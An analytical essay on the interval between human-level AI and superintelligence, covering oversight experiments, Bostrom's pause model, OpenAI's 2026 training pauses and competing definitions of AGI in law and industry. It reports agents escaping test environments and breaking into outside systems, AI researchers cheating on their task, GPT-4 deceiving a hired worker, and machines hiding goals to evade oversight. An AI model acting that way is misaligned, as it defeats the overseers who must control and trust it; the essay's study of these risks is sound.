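Bostrom's distinction between recoverable and final mistakes still holds despite these objections. But whether a mistake is recoverable depends on whether people could still stop or replace all the machines together, and they could lose that ability before any single machine is superintelligent. They could probably recover from a mistake with one human-level machine in a laboratory, but perhaps not from one with a hundred million copies of it running the computers that banks, armies and power grids depend on, even though each copy is no more intelligent than the original.

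AI could pose an existential danger before it surpasses human level. A narrow system could help someone make a catastrophic weapon, and obedient human-level machines could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. In his footnote about robots of human ability, Bostrom considered only a conventional war, but such machines would have a better chance of winning by other means.

It is still reasonable to regard superintelligence as the gravest danger. Human-level machines could defeat humanity only under fairly demanding conditions, such as secure hardware, human allies and cooperation among enormous numbers of copies. Gradual disempowerment would happen only if people let their influence decline for years. A machine far more capable than everyone else could create many of the conditions it needed, and people would have fewer ways to stop it.

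## What the interval could be used for

If people could recover from a mistake with a human-level machine but not from the same mistake with a superintelligence, the interval between the two is their last good chance to find mistakes. It is also when researchers will first have human-level machines to study. Until then, they can only examine weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. During the interval, people could test the machines, have them help with safety research, and decide whether to build anything more capable. How much of this they could finish depends on whether the interval lasts days or decades.

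### A week, a year and twenty years

In a week, a developer can run existing tests and switch off a system that fails them, but finding out why it failed can take longer. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped its most advanced work for eleven days to deal with one security failure. METR spent eleven weeks working out how much AI was speeding up research at a single company.

A year is long enough for several rounds of experiments and for outsiders to check them, but many laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Treaties vary more. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. Negotiators spent about twelve years on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which then took more than four years to come into force. An agreement to limit AI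 would probably be more like the chemical weapons treaty, because rival governments would want to inspect one another's laboratories and data centres.

| Use | A week | A year | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Existing tests on one system | New tests, with outside evaluators | Study of systems over years of ordinary use |
| Safety research | Repairs to known faults | Several rounds of experiments | New theory, and people trained in it |
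| Law | Use of powers that governments already have | Perhaps an emergency law | Laws revised after experience |
| Treaty | Informal promises between leaders | Perhaps a short agreement to pause | Inspection and enforcement |

People could do much of the slow work before the interval begins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends choosing in advance which developments should make governments rethink their plans. Its examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. It also warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the interval lasted one year, an annual review would happen once, possibly in the last month. A government that had already decided which developments to respond to, and how, could act within a week if somebody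 had the authority.

A short interval would hurt some of these activities more than others. Suppose machines speed up AI research tenfold, so that ten years of progress takes one. Safety researchers with the same help would still get ten years of work done before superintelligence arrived, except where they had to wait for experiments. Legislators, courts and voters would have only one year. The estimate for safety researchers assumes that machines are as useful for safety research as for making AI more capable.

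### Learning from machines that cannot take over

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that experiments during the interval would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they separate the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Researchers can experiment only before that point, but their methods have to work after it, when a failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot reach it to repair a fault that appears only in space.

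Conditions would probably change at that point. A machine that cannot win a conflict has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. A more capable machine would also find options that the machines people had tested did not. And many safety methods rely on a person to judge whether an answer is good, which becomes harder as the answers exceed what the person can understand.

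The objection would apply even if the interval lasted twenty years, because some machine would still be the first that could take over. But a longer interval could make that machine much more like the last one people had tested safely. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, argued that such a sharp break between before and after depends on a fast takeoff, which the book does little to defend. If progress comes in small steps, researchers can examine each generation, correct the faults they find, and use machines they trust to help monitor the next ones.

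Chalmers's chain of machines reaches a hundredfold gain in 49 small steps, which would give researchers 49 chances to notice that a method was beginning to fail, compared with two if the gain came in two tenfold jumps. The small steps help most when a method fails gradually, such as a test that catches 95 percent of faults in one generation and 90 percent in the next. They help much less with a machine that hides its goals until it can win, because it might pass all 49 inspections.

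In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well the small steps might work. They modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which can then oversee the next. They measured oversight in four games between overseers and the systems they oversaw, rating both sides on a scale like the one used in chess. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three. The games are crude models of real oversight, but the results suggest that small steps would not be enough by themselves.

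Testing is also difficult because the dangerous step may be running more copies of an existing system rather than building a new generation. A company could test one copy thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and reach the dangerous stage a month later by running a hundred million of them. The tests would therefore have to cover large groups of copies in realistic surroundings, which is slower and more dangerous than testing one copy in a laboratory.

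### Using the machines for safety research

OpenAI once had a plan that relied on human-level AI arriving before superintelligence. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of keeping a superintelligence under human control. The team planned to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher", test it, and then use a great deal of computing power to have it work on controlling machines more capable than itself.

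This plan would make people's task easier, since they would only need to align a machine whose work they could still check. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fails because a machine clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. Leike has argued that checking research is usually easier than doing it, so people could use good ideas from a machine they did not fully trust. Checking is often easier for proofs and programs, but less clearly so for arguments about what an untested machine would do, which are a large part of safety research.

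The team's best-known experiment asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger student. No superhuman student was available, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman machine. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then answered new questions, with some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure was

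share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the perfectly taught copy 90, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that just copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to let it disagree confidently with the weaker model. On chatbot preferences, the original training method recovered only about 10 percent. That result is discouraging because this task is the closest to how companies train their models to behave.

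The experiment shows that a student model can sometimes learn the intended task without copying its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the results might overstate how well the method would work on superhuman models. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about the kinds of task in the test, and there may be no such writing about tasks that only a superhuman machine can do. A superhuman student might also be much better at predicting its supervisors' mistakes, and so more likely to copy them. The experiment also did not test the method on students that were trying to deceive anyone.

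Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and within days the company broke up the Superalignment team, ten months into its planned four years and before it had built its automated researcher. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. The promised 20 percent of computing power was therefore a weak commitment. Any plan to use the interval for safety research could face the same problem, because human-level machines could do capability research equally well, and a company under pressure would have to choose how many to assign to each.

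Anthropic returned to the weak-to-strong experiment in April 2026, this time with AI models as the researchers. Two people first spent seven days trying to improve on known methods with a pair of small open models, and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five more days and recovered 97 percent. Their best method did about half as well on programming problems, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model with the company's ordinary training system. Some of the copies also tried to cheat. One had the student ignore the teacher and give the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right.

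Part of the Superalignment plan has therefore become real. Machines can already do much of the safety research in which a score shows whether an idea has worked, though people must check that the score measures the right thing. No such score exists for many of the most important questions, including whether a method will still work on a machine that could take over. The research has also not made the machines trustworthy, and in November 2026 OpenAI still considered alignment too unreliable to prevent harm by itself during training.

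### Bostrom on where to stop

People could also use the interval to stop, at least for a while. Bostrom, who in 1998 saw no natural stopping point on the path, thought that curiosity, ideology and the pursuit of profit might defeat a ban. Some people might also not mind if machines gradually displaced biological humans.

Almost thirty years later, Bostrom (2026) found in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause begins when a full AGI is technically ready to deploy, so it falls roughly between the two stages. However, he does not tie it to a particular level of ability, and he deliberately did not define AGI and superintelligence precisely.

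His argument starts from life expectancy. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

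This calculation compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait and make the machine safer, they have to weigh the falling risk against the chance of dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the death rate is one in 40 a year before launch and one in 1,400 after a successful one. It then pays to keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in risk > (1 − risk) / 40 − 1 / 1,400

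At a risk of 20 percent, the right-hand side is about 1.9 percentage points. The table applies the rule to a machine that starts at that level of risk.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 99% | About 9 months | 0.5% |

Very slow progress favours a short wait because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because the work is soon done. In the first row, launching is optimal under the model even though the machine has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

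The case for pausing after AGI rather than before it depends on when safety research goes fastest. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then several years at roughly the earlier pace before progress becomes very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts months or a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up AGI development to reach the productive period sooner.

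Bostrom assumes the windfall and has no data on how long each period would last. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that findings from controllable machines may not carry over, the windfall would be smaller than he expects. Hurrying towards AGI would also leave governments less time to prepare. Bostrom suggests that leaders may have more choice about a pause after AGI than about the date AGI arrives, which depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition. But competition would continue after the first company succeeded. Its rivals might be a few months behind, in which case pausing would mean giving up the most valuable lead it had ever had.

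A fixed pause is also a poor substitute for testing how dangerous the machine is. Bostrom models a series of tests that a machine fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, a machine with a 10 percent risk would pass three tests in a row about 73 percent of the time, one with a 20 percent risk about 51 percent of the time, and one with a 95 percent risk about once in 8,000 attempts. Such tests can identify an extremely dangerous machine but cannot reliably distinguish a fairly risky one from a safer one. Even so, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones works better than choosing any date beforehand, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

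The biggest limitation of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it considers only people who are already alive and leaves out future generations, whose existence a catastrophe would prevent. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom explains that he had also meant to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left this for later work that might never be done. His earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile for that goal if they made extinction less likely. The paper's discussion of a pause of a few months therefore shouldn't be read as advice for anyone who gives much weight to future people.

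Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop earlier, with a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He also lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be explosive. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or require an oppressive system to enforce it. Several of these dangers are greater for a long pause before AGI than for a short one after it, though cheating and secret military work could undermine either.

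### OpenAI's pause in 2026

One developer has already paused training without waiting for a natural stopping point. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the new controls and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, the day OpenAI announced it.

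Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that before OpenAI could resume training, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again. This condition is much more useful than a pause of fixed length because people can check whether it has been met. But OpenAI set the condition itself and decided when it had met it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed, about three weeks after the pause ended.

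During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this an aspiration, since it is hard to be as rigorous about systems that change unexpectedly as they become more capable.

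In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules that followed. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to a Japanese news summary of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September incident, monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours.

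These events give some support to both sides of the argument about small steps. OpenAI learned from a failure that did not destroy anything irreplaceable, and its next set of controls was better. But the controls it introduced after July did not prevent the September escape or the need for another pause. Two and a half hours was quick enough for an agent that had sent questions to a chatbot, but it might be too slow for a machine that could copy itself to other computers. Discovering the next gap in the controls with a superintelligence would be dangerous.

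If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a competitor that kept working through the eleven-day pause would lengthen its own by only about 7 percent. This rough calculation explains why a company might stop alone for a week or two but refuse to stop for a year unless its rivals did too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that developers' policies share, commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before safeguards against it are ready. A company would find such a commitment hardest to keep if the safeguards would take years to develop.

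A longer pause would therefore need the cooperation of other companies and governments. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to have to pause again, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that laboratories act together while governments change their incentives and help monitor them. It promises more concrete proposals later. In the week of the September pause, President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI's dangers. He also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

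## How the terms have been used since

Companies and governments can agree to stop at a particular stage only if they mean the same thing by its name. Vinge used the term "human equivalence" and Bostrom used "human-level" AI, and both had separate terms for what would follow. Most people now say AGI, a term that has included machines well above the human level since its first known use in 1997.

### From "human-level AI" to "AGI"

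The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper about nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. The words "or surpass" set no upper limit, so the definition also covers superintelligence.

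The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on only after other people arrived at it independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2007, and an annual conference on AGI began the next year.

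They chose "general" as the opposite of "narrow". The word describes how many kinds of problem a machine can solve, but not how well it solves them. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition asked for the ability to solve complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones. It did not mention human performance, so a machine much less capable than a person might arguably have qualified. But people came to assume that a general machine would also be about as capable as a person, and "AGI" gradually replaced "human-level AI". OpenAI wrote of "human-level AI" when it announced its founding in December 2015, but used "AGI" in its charter of April 2018.

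"AGI" has one advantage over "human-level AI", because it does not suggest a machine that matches people evenly at everything. But it leaves out the comparison with a person, so each writer has to supply one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed avoiding the comparison with people. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A machine that lacked many human abilities could do this if, for example, it were good enough at science, whereas one with every human ability might change little if it cost $500 million a year to run.

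Karnofsky also gave more specific tests, including whether machines could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016. In 2020 his colleague Cotra counted software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that everyone who could profit from it used it. A rise in growth from 3 to 30 percent a year would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three. Because of Cotra's assumption about use, slow adoption doesn't delay the date at which software counts as transformative.

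Defining AI by its effects suits a funder, which cares more about what a technology does to the world than about whether it resembles a mind. But nobody can observe a tenfold rise in growth until it has happened, so the definition is a poor guide to when to start preparing. It also doesn't separate the two stages. Superintelligence would be transformative too, and if it came soon after human-level machines, it might arrive before they had done much to the economy. Genewein and colleagues think AI may cause a series of transformative changes rather than one big step when human-level machines appear, in which case "the arrival of transformative AI" would not be a single event.

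### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts both stages on one scale. It rates a system's performance and separately classifies the system as narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
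|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
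| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish (a chess program) | None |

Morris and her colleagues thought "competent AGI" (Level 2) came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, and they equated the general form of Level 5 with artificial superintelligence. On this scale, the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is the time a general system takes to go from Level 2 to Level 5. The scale also lets people debate which level a system has reached, which is more useful than debating whether it "is AGI".

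The percentile scores compare machines with skilled adults, which suits specialised work, but percentiles cannot measure differences above the best human. Level 5 includes both a machine slightly better than every person and one as far above people as people are above mice. It therefore begins around Chalmers's AI+ and does not distinguish it from his AI++. If Yudkowsky is right that the whole human range is a small dot on the scale of intelligence, Levels 1 to 4 all lie inside that dot, and a system could pass through several of them between two evaluations.

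Legg helped write both *Levels of AGI* and the 2026 Google DeepMind report. The later report raises the threshold for superintelligence from outperforming the best individual to outperforming large groups of experts.

A system also earns a level if it performs at that level on most tasks, even if it does worse on others. This is sensible, because few systems would qualify otherwise, but two "competent" systems could have quite different weaknesses. Morris and her colleagues rated autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. A very capable system could still be only a tool if its users chose to use it that way.

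### OpenAI's definition of AGI

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, which is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is well above parity with one person. A machine that exactly matched a typical worker in every job would not meet it. The comparison is also presumably with the people who do each job, so the systems would have to beat accountants at accounting and chemists at chemistry. Nobody is good at most economically valuable work, so a single system that met the standard would already have a breadth no human has.

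In other respects the charter's definition is easier to meet than some definitions of human-level AI. The word "most" allows large gaps in ability, and "economically valuable" excludes anything that people do only for its own sake. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised machines could also qualify together.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", and likens this to the definition in OpenAI's charter. The two are similar, but this one includes systems that only match people, and it deliberately emphasises performance at tasks rather than autonomous pursuit of goals. A machine that did most jobs as well as people, under constant supervision, would be AGI by this definition but not by OpenAI's.

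OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company was tracking its progress towards AGI on a scale of five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Yet the last stage, AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, is close to the collective ability that other writers reserve for superintelligence.

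OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" a financial meaning. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the two companies needed to agree on when AGI had arrived. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had tied it to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. That figure may be workable in a contract, but it is a poor measure of ability because a change in prices or competition could affect whether the same model qualifies as AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

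### Superintelligence as a company goal

In 2023 OpenAI mostly used the word "superintelligence" when it wrote about danger. In May, Altman and two of his co-founders called for international governance of superintelligence and said that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July, it said it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability, and it still treated the two as separate stages.

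By 2025 OpenAI said it was trying to build superintelligence. Altman wrote in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, and was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In June he wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." Two months later he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term, because people defined it differently.

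Other companies made the same move. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced in January 2024 that the company aimed to build general intelligence. In June 2025 he reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He told investors that superintelligence was now in sight, and that Meta defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which is stricter than Bostrom's "practically every field".

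Microsoft created a superintelligence team in November 2025, shortly after its revised agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. The team's leader, Mustafa Suleyman, called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He said such systems would tend to be specific to one domain and work within limits, and gave medical diagnosis as an example. Bostrom would not have called a diagnostic system a superintelligence, however good it was, because its ability is limited to one domain, which is also why he excluded Deep Blue. Suleyman's choice makes sense as a safety policy, since a machine that excels only at diagnosis is much less likely to escape human control. But building this kind of "superintelligence" means staying out of the second stage, and a reader who knew only Bostrom's definition would think Microsoft planned to enter it.

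Companies may have changed their vocabulary because they had come to believe that AGI was near and had begun to plan for what came next. They were also competing for researchers and investors, and a more ambitious goal would stand out once every rival was building AGI. The public statements cannot show which reason mattered more. The term "AGI" is still in use. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that the company's new Astra model could qualify as AGI.

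### Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners moved to the higher threshold at about the same time as the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, an existing product. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

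The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The choice of threshold probably helped unite such different people. A ban on machines that outperform everyone at everything appears to leave existing products alone, so someone who uses a chatbot every day and hopes for new medicines can support it.

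The choice also makes the prohibition harder to apply. A company can tell whether the model it plans to train will be larger than GPT-4, but it may not know whether a system outperforms all humans until after building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence similarly, as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and proposes postponing it, potentially for decades. Anyone who wants to prevent such a system has to stop its developers at some earlier point, and critics have asked the campaigns to name that point. Campaigners can fairly answer that a public statement need not be as precise as a law, but lawmakers would have to specify the point.

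### Two stages in law

Some lawmakers have kept the two stages separate. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, treats human-level AI as approaching and superintelligence as a later possibility. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, citing AI's advance "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". The programme would help Congress determine whether controlled AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would prepare options, including nationalisation, in case that seemed likely.

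This bill would use the interval to gather evidence, but slowly. The programme would begin within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the first full plan would be due within 360 days, and updates would follow at least yearly. If the interval lasted only a year, Congress might receive the plan after superintelligence had arrived.

According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the campaigning non-profit ControlAI also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. The bill is intended to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, though bills of this type very rarely become law.

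### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill on 3 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the proposal, gave two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would only have to meet one. The first covered systems that could "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in many fields, including any system that someone could easily modify to reach that standard. The second covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

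Because of the word "match", the ban covers human-level AI. A machine that equalled people across a broad range of tasks, but exceeded them at none, would legally be a superintelligence. The press release from Sanders's Senate office, however, described AI that would surpass human intelligence, so the sponsors were using two different thresholds on the day of the announcement.

When they introduced the bill on 23 September, the definition no longer included the word "match". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. This is still a low threshold for superintelligence, because a machine could meet it by beating people in most domains by a small margin, and the definition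 does not specify which people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so a machine that met that definition would probably be illegal under the bill.

The alternative definition, based on disempowerment, describes the danger more directly. It could cover the huge population of human-level copies that Karnofsky described, for example. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so a court would have to rely on arguments about what the system could do.

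The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. Stan reports that a summary of the bill sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Computing power is at least measurable, and the EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, developers four years from now could match a model trained today with 10<sup>25</sup> operations by using about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the limit.

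The bill bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that these are six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

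Reason's main criticism is that this would outlaw AI that companies already have. It quotes a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The objection is strong. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic leaves room to argue about "greatly accelerate", but the sponsors have already conceded "automate". The trait of deceiving humans might also cover older models. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker it had hired online would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines.

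The sponsors have not fully answered this objection. Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This responds to the charge that the bill would halt AI in general, but the leading companies' best models could still fall under the ban on precursors. The sponsors' early summary suggests a milder approach to some traits, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Sanders may also think the bill should cover existing systems. He argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

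In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support. Such a bill would stop trying to define superintelligence and instead ban one route to it, much as Good's 1959 threshold depended only on whether a machine could design a better one. But according to Reason, when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A narrow law would still have to distinguish a machine that improves its successor from a programmer's assistant that does the same thing more slowly.

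Some people who share the sponsors' concerns think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, supports a federal AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, even one of several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a permanent ban that the United States would adopt alone. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass.

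The table compares the definitions that companies, campaigners, researchers and lawmakers have adopted.

| Source | Term | Comparison group | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | Humans, whom it must outperform | Most economically valuable work |
| *Levels of AGI*, Level 2 | Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | AGI | Humans, whom it may only match | Most economically valuable work |
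| *Levels of AGI*, Level 5 | Artificial superintelligence | Every person | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Meta | Superintelligence | Human intelligence | Every way |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | None fixed | Often a single domain |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | All humans, by a significant margin | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Artificial superintelligence | Humans | All cognitive tasks |
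| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | Artificial superintelligence | Humans, whom it may only match | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| The bill as introduced, according to Stan | Artificial superintelligence | Humans, whom it must beat | Most domains or tasks |

The earlier version of the bill has a lower threshold for "superintelligence" than OpenAI's charter has for "AGI". Only the Statement on Superintelligence requires AI to outperform people by a significant margin, a requirement Bostrom had included in his definition with the words "much smarter".

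### A forecast and a speech

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoided the term AGI, which he found imprecise, and wrote instead of "powerful AI". He described it as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", working at ten to a hundred times human speed and running as millions of copies. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

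News reports and lists of predictions have often given this as Amodei's date for AGI, but he was describing something that would probably count as superintelligence even by Google DeepMind's strict definition. Even a million copies of it, working at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of expert work in a year. The group of experts in Google DeepMind's definition, if it had 50,000 members, would do half a million person-years of work in a decade.

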